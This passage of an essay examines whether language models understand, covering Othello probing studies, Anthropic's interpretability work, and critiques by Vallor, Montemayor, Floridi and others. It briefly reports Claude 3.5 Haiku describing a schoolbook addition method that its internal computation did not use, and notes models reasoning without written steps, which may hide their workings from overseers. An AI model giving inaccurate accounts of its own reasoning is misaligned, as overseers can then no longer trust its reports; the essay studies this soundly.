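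Shanahan rejected the idea that models cut and paste, since a program that only did that couldn't solve reasoning problems it had never seen. He also allowed that training might produce unexpected inner mechanisms. But he argued that a bare model, whatever its mechanisms, can't check its words against the world as a person can by looking, asking somebody or consulting a book.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, regretted wording that had made him sound like a reductionist. He had meant to give advice about using words like "belief", which people first applied to creatures that find things out and then act differently. A simple chatbot can't go and check whether a pot is full of water. He thinks the word becomes more fitting as developers add images, web searches and robot bodies. His argument concerns what the whole system can do, so discoveries about the inside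 of a text-only network hardly affect it, though they do affect the claim that such a network contains only correlations between words.

### Finding a board inside a network

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested that claim on a small GPT-type network, using the board game Othello. It named Bender and Koller among those who thought training on sequences was inherently limiting.

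In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so nobody can tell a disc's present colour just from the move that placed it.

Li and colleagues trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as C5 and D6. They gave it no board or rules and trained it only to predict the next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. They then trained another copy without the games that open at C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so it can't simply have memorised the games.

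To find out whether the network kept track of the board, they read its inner state and then changed it:

1. Run the network on many games, and after each move record the 512 numbers that one of its layers produces.
2. Use the rules to work out which squares are empty, black or white at that point.
3. Train a separate small program, called a probe, to predict the state of each square from the 512 numbers.
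4. Test the probe on positions it hasn't seen, and compare it with a probe for a network that has had no training.
5. Alter the numbers until the probe reports a different disc on one square, let the network finish its calculation, and check whether the moves it predicts are legal on the altered board.

An accurate probe shows that the network contains information about the board, but the network might not use it. Altering the numbers tests whether it does.

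The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then made 1,000 alterations that produced boards reachable in a legal game and 1,000 that produced unreachable ones. They counted both the legal moves the network missed and the illegal moves it predicted as errors. The network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the altered reachable boards, and the alterations cut this to 0.12. For the unreachable boards, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game contained any of the unreachable boards, so the network's predictions for them can't have come from what usually followed those boards in training.

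A doubt remained because the probe was itself a small neural network. It might have worked out the board from scattered clues that the main network never put together. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of this doubt by asking whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. A much simpler probe then got up to 99.6% of squares right. It multiplies each of the layer's numbers (x) by a fixed weight (w) and adds up the results:

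score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂x₅₁₂

The probe computes such a score for "mine", "yours" and "empty" and picks the highest. Researchers can also use the weights to change the numbers inside the network. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the weights for "mine" were 1 and 3. The score would be 2 × 1 + (−1) × 3 = −1. Adding half of each weight to the matching number gives 2.5 and 0.5, which raises the score to 4. When Nanda and colleagues changed the real network's numbers in this way to flip discs, errors fell from an average of 2.72 to 0.10.

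These experiments refute the general claim that a network trained on sequences can learn only which items tend to follow which, because the network built a record of the board from sequences of moves and used it to make predictions. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found very similar board features in all of them.

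Bender and Koller could still reply that nothing connected the network's record to actual discs. The researchers already knew what an Othello board was, and they labelled the probe's answers accordingly. The network was in much the same position as Michael's octopus, which knew how the colours were arranged but not which was which.

### How much of a board it was

The network also took shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, it often identified the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board. Late in the game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Altering the network's internal representation of the board still changed the predicted moves in these endgames, which suggests that the network used more than one method at once.

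*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) raises a more serious doubt. It tests a trained network by giving it a new task and examining how it generalises to new cases. A network that relies on the board should treat two positions alike when their boards match, but the Othello networks tended to treat positions alike when they allowed the same next moves. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and a network that has to predict only the next move gains little by distinguishing them. The probes did find the board, but this result suggests that the network relied on it much less when learning something new. Models that did better on this kind of test were also better at learning new tasks that depended on the underlying world.

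Othello is also a very small world, with 64 squares, three possible states for each and nothing hidden. Success there doesn't show that a network can keep track of everyday events, such as what happens to a thirsty person with a cold and two kinds of juice.

### Adding two numbers and planning a rhyme

Language models are harder to interpret than the Othello network because a single number in a layer may help to represent dozens or hundreds of things. In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey traced calculations inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a helper network to rewrite the numbers as a short list of active features, each responding to something people could recognise, and then tracked how some features switched on others.

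Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the researchers' finding that the model ran several calculations in parallel to add 36 and 59. One put the answer near 92, another gave its last digit as 5, and another gave its last two digits as 95. The model combined these results to get 95. The rough estimate and the last digit alone would have been enough, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

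So the model hadn't just looked up a memorised sum, but it hadn't used the method people learn at school either. Yet when the researchers asked how it had got 95, its answer described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Presumably the model learned to add by predicting the answers to sums, and learned to explain addition by predicting what people write about it. Nothing in that training would make the explanation match the calculation. The explanation is a strong example of what Marcus and Davis called fluent text with nothing behind it, although the model did have a working method for adding.

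The rhyme experiment tested whether a model that writes one word at a time and never goes back plans ahead. A rhyme is easy to miss without some preparation, so the researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to grab it. Features for "rabbit" became active before the model had written any of the second line, and it then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the line ended in "habit". When they activated features for "green" instead, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. Although its basic training had been to predict the next word, the model had chosen the last word of the line in advance and was writing towards it.

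The helper networks aren't fully reliable. Beckmann and Queloz note that these networks can split one feature into several or pick up statistical accidents, so the results of changing a feature are better evidence than the name a researcher gives it. These experiments also don't show what went on inside GPT-3. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a later model with further training, and OpenAI never released GPT-3's parameters, so outsiders couldn't examine them. The closest evidence comes from GPT-2, which is smaller and trained only on text. In 2023, researchers identified the parts of GPT-2 that work out whether one number is greater than another.

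### Grades of understanding

Some philosophers now judge models by findings of this kind. In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski criticises Microsoft researchers for assessing GPT's intelligence from the outside. He wants to know what a model's parts represent and which procedures they carry out.

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as grasping connections, and distinguish three grades of it based on what is inside the network.

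| Grade | What the network has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One feature that responds to a thing however it is described | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet |
| State of the world | Links between features that match the facts, and in some cases change with them | The board in the Othello network |
| Principled | A compact procedure that replaces many memorised cases | A small network's method for clock arithmetic |

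The Golden Gate Bridge feature became active for mentions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When Anthropic's researchers set the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." Hofstadter had concluded that no concepts lay behind GPT-3's answers, partly because of what it wrote about the same bridge. The finding doesn't show whether GPT-3 had concepts, but a model released two years after his essay had something that functioned at least partly as one.

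The clock arithmetic example is the most detailed. The network had to add two numbers below 113 and subtract 113 if the result was 113 or more, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. At first it memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers took it apart and found that it was treating numbers as turns around a circle. To add a and b, it gives every possible answer c a score:

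score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

Here k is how many times faster a circle turns than the slowest one. The right answer, 13, scores 1 on every circle. The wrong answer 12 scores 0.998 on the slowest circle (k = 1) but −0.61 on a circle with k = 40. The network adds the scores from five circles turning at different speeds, and only the right answer scores well on all of them.

This is a general method, and the training data contained only examples of it. Beckmann and Queloz argue that it meets the main conditions philosophers have set for understanding why something is so, because it brings many facts under one principle and applies to new cases. People who think that understanding requires consciousness, or a life among other speakers, won't accept this as any grade of understanding. This disagreement is about the concept of understanding, so examining the insides of more networks won't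 settle it.

Beckmann and Queloz are much less positive about what large models usually do. They call such a model a "motley mix" of mechanisms, with recited text, crude shortcuts and general procedures operating at once. In one study they cite, researchers found a mechanism that handled the logic of simple arguments correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to the content could outweigh it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument that began "All apples are vegetations" than an equally valid one about apples being fruit. When another group removed the parameters that mattered for only a few inputs, the model became worse at reciting text and recalling facts but kept most of its ability to reason logically. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people use shortcuts too, but they think people are better at noticing when a shortcut fails and overriding it.

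This mix of mechanisms fits some of what Marcus and Davis wrote. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* they repeated Marcus's earlier description of neural networks' knowledge as "spotty and pointillistic", which still describes these findings well. They may even have been right about the grape juice, if a shortcut learned from stories about poison overrode whatever else GPT-3 had picked up about drinks. But they were wrong to add "nothing more", which their examples couldn't show and which later work on similar networks contradicts. Shevlin's comparison with phones described the task fairly but gave readers a poor idea of how a network might do it. Chalmers was closest, since mindless training did produce mechanisms that were more than word counts. However, researchers have so far found only particular abilities, such as tracking a game board or adding, which fall well short of the general intelligence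 he had in mind.

None of this helps a user know which mechanism produced a given answer. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success can't show whether a model relied on a principle or on many shortcuts. Shanahan had made a similar point about reasoning in *Talking About Large Language Models*, writing that to trust a bare model's arguments fully, someone would have to reverse engineer it and find a mechanism that really follows the logic. Asking a model to explain itself is no substitute, as one model's account of carrying the 1 showed.

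## Understanding as lasting work and shared attention

In the July 2020 symposium by Zimmermann and colleagues, Shannon Vallor argued that understanding is work that people keep up over many years, so nobody will find it in a single performance. Even a complete account of how GPT-3 produced one answer would therefore leave out what she thinks matters most. Carlos Montemayor wrote in the same symposium that GPT-3 lacked the kind of attention two people share when they talk about something. Both described a speaker's connection to other speakers over time, and developers have changed a good deal about that connection since 2020.

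### Work that carries over

Vallor wrote that understanding is "not an act but a labor". People connect their ideas to one another and to the people, things and places around them, and they have to repair these connections when they break. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a drug is safe, then reads the next day that it isn't. She has to call the patient, think again about everyone else who takes the drug, and perhaps argue with a colleague who still prescribes it. On Vallor's view, the doctor's understanding of the drug consists in doing this work.

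The argument against GPT-3 has four steps:

1. To understand something is to take part in this continuing work, which people share.
2. Only a system whose earlier efforts affect its later ones can take part.
3. GPT-3 makes up each text afresh from patterns in its training data, whatever it wrote before.
4. So GPT-3 doesn't understand anything.

Her forecast that GPT-3's next version would fail in the same ways depends on a further claim, that this labour has a function in intelligence. She credited Hubert Dreyfus, an early philosophical critic of AI, with seeing that the field's real obstacle was understanding, not performance.

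The first two steps are claims about what understanding is, and the case of Henry Molaison is a difficulty for them. After brain surgery in 1953, at the age of 27, he could form almost no new lasting memories of events, yet he could still follow a conversation and do crosswords. Little that he did on Monday affected what he did on Tuesday, but it would be strange to say that he understood nothing. Vallor could answer that Molaison had 27 years of the work behind him. But if past work can be enough, GPT-3 had a kind of past too, in its training. She would have to explain why that doesn't count, perhaps because nobody shared it with the network and the network had nothing at stake. That may be right, but it is a different reason from the lack of memory.

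The forecast is easier to check, because any reader can see whether an essay keeps reversing its position. Vallor's main example was an essay on whether AI can be conscious, which Raphaël Millière had prompted GPT-3 to write. She complained that it reversed its position every few sentences, and she thought this happened because GPT-3 was imitating the activity of writing such an essay, not trying to build a view that would stand up to questions. The reversals are poor evidence for her diagnosis, though, because the earlier sentences were still part of GPT-3's input when it contradicted them. The lack of a past can't explain these reversals, and developers might fix them without giving the program a past.

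In February 2021, Vallor expanded the piece into a long essay, *The Thoughts The Civilized Keep*. She compared GPT-3 to somebody who reaches the flanks of Everest by catapult, since each task is a separate leap. She also contrasted a songbird that mimics a lullaby with a new father who sings, however badly, a version of the one his mother sang to him. Only the father's song belongs to a history that gives lullabies their point. Among other failures, she noted that GPT-3 had muddled causes and effects in a story about a broken window and couldn't tell reliable scholarship from racist fantasy.

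The new essay repeats the passage that contained Vallor's forecast almost word for word, but leaves out the forecast. Instead, she expected "more stable, adaptable and robust forms of unthinking intelligence" to replace GPT-3's unreliable performance. The stronger models that followed GPT-3 had not yet appeared, so she hadn't dropped the forecast because of their success. She now separated understanding from good performance more clearly, which made her position more consistent but harder to test.

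Downes (2023), in *Understanding is not an act but a Labor*, called this another argument from first principles about what AI can't do, and replied that nothing puts such labour beyond an AI in principle. Vallor had already granted this, writing in 2020 that something other than animal mechanisms could in principle do the work, and allowing in 2021 that machines might one day join in. She claimed that nobody had built GPT-3 to do it, so the question is whether anyone has built a later system that does.

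### Looking at the same thing

Montemayor argued that people and other animals communicate because they need things from their surroundings and care about getting them. This communication depends on joint attention, in which two creatures attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other is attending to it. A toddler who points at a dog, for instance, looks round to check that her father has seen it too. Through such exchanges, people learn what to expect of each other and whom to trust. GPT-3 had no needs and shared no surroundings with its users, so Montemayor thought its output looked like language but felt unnatural and potentially manipulative.

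He left open the possibility that machines could one day communicate. He wanted designers to build attention into them, and he predicted that biased, risky and odd outputs would remain a problem until then.

The commenter who was almost certainly Cameron Buckner answered that GPT-3 already had attention of a sort. GPT-3 is a transformer, a network design that dates from a 2017 paper called "Attention Is All You Need". In a transformer, attention is a calculation that decides how much each earlier token should influence the one the network is processing:

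1. For every token, the network calculates three lists of numbers. The query represents what sort of information would be useful at this point, the key what sort of information the token can supply, and the value the information itself.
2. The network compares the current token's query with the key of each token so far, by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. A better match gives a higher score (s).
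3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds up the results, and uses the total to update the numbers that represent the current token.

The third step uses this formula, where n is the number of tokens so far:

weight of token j = e^(s_j) ÷ [e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n)]

Suppose a network is processing "he" in "Bob chased the Frisbee until he", and "Bob" scores 2, "chased" 1 and "Frisbee" 0, ignoring the other words. Raising e (about 2.72) to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The network's representation of "he" then contains a lot of information from "Bob". GPT-3 did this 96 times in parallel in each of its 96 layers. These parallel channels, called heads, acquire their roles during training, so one may come to link pronouns with names while another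 tracks the structure of paragraphs.

The commenter imagined a user telling GPT-3 that Bob had died, that the user used to talk to him every day and that they played Frisbee in the park. GPT-3 replies that Bob was a great man, and the user explains that he was a dog. The commenter expected this correction to shift weight from "talk" to "Frisbee", so that the rest of the conversation would suit a dog. He thought this was at least related to how one person redirects another's attention. He was guessing, because he had access only to GPT-2, and he asked somebody else to try it. He also put "attention" in quotation marks and warned against assuming that engineers and Montemayor meant the same thing by it.

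A transformer's attention weights don't amount to joint attention, although both kinds of attention are selective. *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* reserves "context" for the world people live in and uses "co-text" for the numerical relations between one piece of text and others. A transformer's weights select among pieces of co-text. Joint attention requires a second party and something for both parties to look at together, but the transformer's calculation requires neither, and it runs in the same way when a model continues a list of prime numbers. A chatbot that answers a question about a user's photograph comes closer, because the user and the program are at least processing the same picture, but nothing in the calculation depends on whether the user is looking.

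GPT-3 already had attention in the engineers' sense, so Montemayor's prediction must have been about joint attention, or something near it. The part about odd outputs has fared badly. Chatbots produce far fewer of them than GPT-3 did, mainly after instruction tuning and later training that nobody designed to create joint attention. Montemayor could reply that human raters teach a model something about mutual expectations when they reward it for doing what a person wanted. That is a fair point, but if that is enough, the prediction is very easy to satisfy.

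He was more accurate about bias. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave recent models ten moral scenarios, each in three versions that differed only in people's demographic details. GPT-5.5's verdict varied across versions in two of the ten scenarios, or in one if it reasoned at length first. Claude's and Gemini's varied in one either way. Ten scenarios are very few, and the test can't show whether marginalised groups received the harsher verdicts, but the verdicts shouldn't vary with demographic details at all.

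### One program, many speakers

Amanda Askell observed that GPT-3 had no coherent identity or belief state across contexts, as her example of Sarah and Bob showed. She traced this to the training text, which many different people had written. Chalmers likewise called GPT-3 a chameleon that could take the shape of many agents. Askell's point may explain the GPT-3 essay Vallor discussed better than Vallor's own account does. The web contains plenty of writing for and against conscious machines, and nothing in GPT-3's training determined which side it should imitate, so it was likely to produce an essay that kept changing sides.

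Vallor had complained that nothing in GPT-3 was built for understanding, and the commenter suggested components that engineers could add. They could connect GPT-3 to networks that process images or sounds, and give it a store of important events from its past interactions. They could also add a written account of itself that the system would keep up to date and use in every prediction. He also proposed a control module for choosing between conflicting actions and a module for modelling other people's minds.

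Developers have mostly fixed GPT-3's lack of identity by other means. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) describes one account of how this works. Learning to predict text teaches a model a range of characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Some of the other characters still appear in the model's behaviour. Anthropic reports that Claude once told employees it would deliver snacks in person, dressed in a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The company thinks such human-like behaviour is largely the default rather than something developers have to instil.

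Askell later worked on the problem herself. Skorburg noted in *Philosophers and Anthropic's Claude* (2025) that Askell was in charge of "character training" at Anthropic. Skorburg also quotes an interview in which Askell says she wants Claude to behave the way one would ideally want anyone in its position to behave.

### How firmly later models hold a view

The failure that Vallor used as her example has largely disappeared. When asked for an essay on whether AI can be conscious, today's leading chatbots normally take a position and keep to it, or say they will present both sides and then do so. Anyone can check this by repeating Millière's experiment.

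Models have also become more consistent when a question is reworded. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, five models gave the same moral verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of scenarios that described the same situation in different words. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) checked whether models gave compatible answers to several questions on the same topic. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a descendant of GPT-3, had a consistency rate of 50% on atheism and on democracy, while the other models tested had 100%.

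Lopez-Sola and colleagues came closest to repeating Askell's test with Sarah and Bob. They gave eight models two surveys designed around human psychology, and counted a model as believing something if assuming so helped predict its behaviour. One survey has 18 items on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, and the other has 42 questions about human nature, morality, knowledge and similar subjects. Each model's answers varied little over ten runs. The researchers then added one sentence beforehand, such as "You are a philosopher" or "You are a tax accountant."

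On the first survey, the philosopher sentence had no effect and the accountant sentence had only a small one. On the second, the philosopher sentence shifted answers towards a more spiritual view of reality, and the accountant sentence shifted them towards respect for hierarchy. The persona of a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes changed the most answers, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to play that part. A one-line introduction therefore still affects many answers, but it no longer replaces one set of basic beliefs with another, as it did with GPT-3. A longer, 171-word prompt about mindfulness and compassion shifted more than half of the positions in the second survey.

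The researchers also gave the first survey to a Llama model before and after its later training. Its answers mostly fell within the normal human range before this training, but afterwards it rated the world as less good, less safe and less alive. At least part of a model's steady outlook therefore comes from the training its developer does after the model has learned to predict text.

Arguing with a model is a harder test than giving it a new role. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how well the factual beliefs of 12 open models survived changes in the surrounding information. Median stability was 0.88 for beliefs about where cities are and 0.71 for beliefs about what medicines treat. Some beliefs were less stable than others to which the model gave the same probability, and repeated challenges usually moved the less stable ones further.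 A model's confidence in a fact therefore doesn't show how easily a user could change that belief by arguing.

Long conversations produce the worst results. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4's answers on political issues shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side. The models' choices of tools changed in line with their answers, so the shifts affected their behavior as well as their stated beliefs.

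*The Chameleon Nature of LLMs* (2025) happens to repeat Chalmers's comparison. It tested models that could search the web, and even the steadiest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, changed its stance nearly twice per conversation. The results hardly varied with the temperature setting, so random sampling didn't cause the changes. The models adapted to the phrasing of each new question instead of keeping to their earlier answers.

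People who discuss a moral dilemma for an hour should be open to changing their answers, and a shift of 54.7% doesn't show whether the arguments were good. But the phrasing of a question is no reason to change sides. Doing so is close to what Vallor meant by a position that won't hold steady under pressure, though this instability now takes a conversation to appear, whereas GPT-3 showed it within a few sentences of its own.

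### Memory and learning after release

A person who changes her mind in a discussion normally keeps the new opinion afterward. A chatbot without memory is too easily persuaded during a conversation and loses any new opinion when the conversation ends, which fits Vallor's description of efforts that never add up to anything.

Developers have partly changed this. OpenAI began adding memory to ChatGPT in February 2024, and in April 2025 it let the chatbot draw more generally on a user's past conversations. These systems save notes or search old conversations, then add the relevant text to the prompt. The result is much like the commenter's store of past events, though it consists mainly of ordinary text. His suggestion about perception also came true when developers added image input.

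The third step of Vallor's argument is no longer true of such a product, because what it wrote last month can affect what it writes today. The step is still true of the network on its own, whose parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. Whether the product or the network matters depends on an older argument in philosophy. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps addresses in a notebook. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory, because he relies on it as other people rely on their brains. By the same reasoning, saved notes could be part of a chatbot's memory.

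Such notes are a poor substitute for what the doctor does, however. If a user corrects a chatbot about a drug, the correction may go into that user's notes, but it doesn't reach other users who asked about the same drug. Developers train models further after release, but they usually issue the result as a new version. Vallor described understanding as a labour that people perform together, but a correction that stays in one account isn't shared with anyone. An agent that can send messages and update a common file could do more of this work if somebody sets it the task.

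### A character set out in writing

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a long document that describes the character, values and behaviour it wants Claude to have, and which it uses in training. thezvi names Askell as one of the people who drove it in *Claude's Constitutional Structure*. Anthropic asks Claude in the document to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing or observing it, and to try to predict its own behaviour accurately. The document looks like an attempt to supply the coherent identity that Askell found missing in 2020.

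The constitution also resembles the written self-account that the commenter proposed, although his version would record what the system had done, while the constitution mainly describes what Claude should be like. But Anthropic says that several Claude models contributed to the text, so earlier models had some influence on the training of later ones.

One passage, on why Claude should be cautious if it discovers apparent fraud while working on a task, reads almost like a concession to Vallor. It says that Claude often knows little about the wider situation and can't always check claims, take time to reflect or consult trusted colleagues before acting. Anthropic offers these limits as practical reasons for restraint, not as a theory of understanding, but they are much like the ones Vallor thought GPT-3 had.

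Anthropic also admits that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to the document. In December, Jack Lindsey of the company's interpretability team wrote more bluntly in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a serious limitation, because a person who was honest only in the situations where someone had taught her to be honest would hardly have an honest character.

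More encouragingly, researchers at Anthropic found in May 2026 that training on documents about the constitution, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved behaviour in tests that looked nothing like the training material. Examples of good behaviour were often not enough, and training the model to explain why some actions were better than others worked better. The two findings are compatible if training on reasons generalises more widely than training on examples, though Lindsey's remark came seven months later and suggests that the problem is far from solved.

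The report that accompanied Claude 4 in 2025, which Skorburg quotes, also gives some evidence of stable preferences, since Claude avoided harmful tasks in several kinds of experiment. But when two copies of Claude talked to each other, their conversations tended to drift towards gratitude and abstract spiritual language. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that several models do this, and that such conversations shift the models' answers to the surveys. A character that reliably drifts in one direction is more predictable than GPT-3's, but it is still not stable by itself.

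### Where Vallor and Montemayor went next

Vallor later used a different image, the mirror. In a 2024 interview with New Humanist, she called AI systems "mathematical mirrors of our minds", not intelligent minds themselves. In her lecture *In a Mirror, Dimly* that year, she compared training data to light and a model's output to a reflection. She said a reflection of a mind doesn't think, just as a reflection of a flame doesn't burn. The output involves no more thinking when it is right than when it is wrong.

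She also returned to the catapult analogy, this time with a robot landing on the mountain. She argued that thinking, like climbing, is a skill people gain through practice, and that someone who flies to the top learns nothing about the mountain. So her standard for understanding has not changed since 2020, but by February 2021 she had already dropped her forecast that a machine without understanding must fail visibly. A good essay from a current chatbot would have counted against the view she first published, but it doesn't count against her present one.

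One of the lecture's checkable claims was that a language model is unlikely to reply "I don't really know" unless the user has told it to. By late 2026 this was wrong about Gemini 4 Argon, which rarely guesses when it lacks an answer, but still a fair description of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Vallor also said that when a model explains how it reached an answer, it makes up the most plausible path. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this when it claimed to have carried the 1. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the text may now reveal less of how a model works. This supports Vallor's distrust of the explanations but not the claim that no reasoning takes place, since something inside the network is solving the problem. Her remark that these tools can't think their way out of a paper bag unless its shape was in the training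 data is even harder to defend now that models solve research-level mathematics problems.

Montemayor has kept attention at the centre of his account and said more about what it requires. His 2023 book, *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence*, continues the themes of his symposium piece with chapters on the handicaps of unemotional machines and on human needs. According to the AITEC Podcast's *A Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence*, he discusses the possibility of an intelligent agent without consciousness, so a machine wouldn't necessarily have to feel anything to meet his standard. On his social media feed, he shared a post about a paper which argues that attention requires interests.

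This develops the 2020 argument, in which he had already written that only creatures with needs care whether their words succeed. It also makes clearer why a transformer's weights were never going to satisfy him, since a network can give "Bob" a weight of 67% without having any interest in Bob. But if interests are what count, he needs a way to tell whether a machine has them. An agent that keeps pursuing a task through obstacles behaves as if it has an interest in finishing, and Claude's steady avoidance of harmful tasks looks like a preference. In 2020 he could point to GPT-3's strange outputs as a sign that something was missing. Most of those have disappeared, so he now has to explain what else would distinguish a machine that has interests from one that only acts as though it does.

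## Forecasts of general intelligence

While Vallor and Montemayor wrote about what GPT-3 lacked, others in 2020 gave nearly opposite views of where programs like it were heading. In the July symposium by Zimmermann and colleagues, Chalmers wrote that GPT-3 was showing "hints of general intelligence". In November, Floridi and Chiriatti called any interpretation of GPT-3 as the beginning of general AI "merely uninformed science fiction". They warned that people who can't tell machine-written text from human text can get confused, and cited the symposium in a footnote for philosophical examples.

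### A mindless path

Chalmers didn't think GPT-3 contained any major new technology, but its range impressed him. Earlier programs had done well in one specialised domain, such as a game, whereas GPT-3 could hold a conversation, play some chess and Go (not especially well) and write short computer programs from an informal description.

One of his examples came from his time as a graduate student in Hofstadter's laboratory, where students used letter puzzles to study intelligence, such as "If abc changes to abd, what does iijjkk change to?" Changing only the last letter gives iijjkl, but treating the letters as three pairs gives iijjll, which carries over more of the pattern. Melanie Mitchell, a fellow student, devised Copycat, a program for these puzzles that took years to write. When she later tried the puzzles on GPT-3, it did reasonably well, giving answers like iijjll. It was not as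 good as Copycat, but nobody had built it for letter puzzles.

Chalmers inferred that there might be a "mindless path" to artificial general intelligence, since training only on the statistics of text had produced some general abilities. He forecast that engineers might overcome the limits of language models by coupling them to other mechanisms, which has already come true in models that process images and control robots. He also expected a "trough of disillusionment" after the excitement, and judged human-level AGI "still probably decades away", but said the timelines were shortening.

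Chalmers took the term "trough" from the hype cycle, a curve that the consultancy Gartner uses to describe how excitement about a technology peaks, collapses and recovers. Some later models disappointed people, but no general collapse in excitement followed GPT-3, and two years later ChatGPT brought the same kind of model to a far larger public.

Askell, writing in the same symposium, was more interested in how GPT-3 took on new tasks. She compared fine-tuning to cramming for one exam, and in-context learning to wandering into a series of exam rooms, looking at the instructions and some sample questions, and doing fairly well in each. She stressed that GPT-3 was far from human level on most tasks.

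To test GPT-3 on something new, she made up a language called Roish and gave it a task in that language, and it worked out the rule. She asked whether it was generalising to a new task or only combining things it had already seen, and said she had started to doubt that the two are easy to tell apart. Her question matters for Chalmers's path because most people would expect a program that can only recombine its training text to run out of new results fairly soon.

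### Solving problems without intelligence

Floridi and Chiriatti judged GPT-3 to be as intelligent, conscious and perceptive "as an old typewriter". Their verdict came from a thesis Floridi had published in 2017, that AI is decoupling the ability to solve a problem from any need to be intelligent to do so. GPT-3 also did poorly on their three tests, but the verdict didn't depend on those results.

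Floridi and Chiriatti give the example of a robotic lawnmower, which produces the same lawn as a person would but without any of the intelligence a person uses. Nobody concludes from the cut grass that the mower thinks. They treat a good essay or sonnet the same way, because they care about how a result is produced rather than how good it is.

The thesis sets no limit on what machines can do. They wrote that how far the decoupling can go is "an entirely open question", and they thought "what computers cannot do" had never been a convincing title for a publication. A machine can therefore write a sonnet, pass for a person or prove a theorem without giving them any reason to change their verdict.

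But they do treat failure in the imitation game as proof that a machine isn't intelligent. They are right that passing doesn't prove the opposite. However, they also write that excellent output "means nothing" about the true intelligence of its source, and this is hard to square with letting failure count. Suppose someone thinks a machine has a 10% chance of being intelligent. Every intelligent machine would pass a certain test, and so would half of the unintelligent ones. If the machine fails, the chance drops to zero. If it passes, the chance rises to 18%:

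0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.18

A pass leaves the chance at 10% only if every unintelligent machine would pass too, in which case no machine ever fails and the test is useless. So success at a task is no evidence of intelligence only if performance on that task is completely decoupled from intelligence. That is easy to believe about mowing lawns, but for research mathematics it needs an argument, which the comparison with a lawnmower doesn't provide.

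Floridi's *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) applied the thesis to ChatGPT and its rivals. He wrote that these models "do not think, reason or understand" and are not a step towards any science-fiction AI. In his account, they work statistically on the form of texts to do what people do by working with meaning. He compared them to lazy students who take a little from each of a dozen references and hand in a coherent essay without understanding or adding much.

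Floridi now also credited the models with agency. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Floridi wrote that a sea wave also makes a difference to the world but, unlike ChatGPT, can't learn to make a better one. He considered this a new form of agency and summed it up as *agere sine intelligere*, acting without understanding.

Floridi again relied on failures. When he asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, it gave a silly answer, which he took to illustrate a mechanism that understands nothing. "Forget passing the Turing Test", he wrote, two years before GPT-4.5 passed it. Such errors were weak evidence because, as he knew, they tend to disappear soon after someone reports them. He judged machines by how they get their results, and that requires evidence from inside the network. Researchers have since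 found that a network trained on Othello moves keeps an internal record of the board, and that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses rhymes in advance. Neither finding shows that a model grasps meaning, but both show that the word "statistically" leaves out much of what these networks do.

### The argument that conversation is impossible

While Floridi could accept any performance, Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, denied that machines would ever perform well enough. Jobst Landgrebe worked at a German company called Cognotekt, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They finished the paper some six months before GPT-3 appeared. Their argument has four steps:

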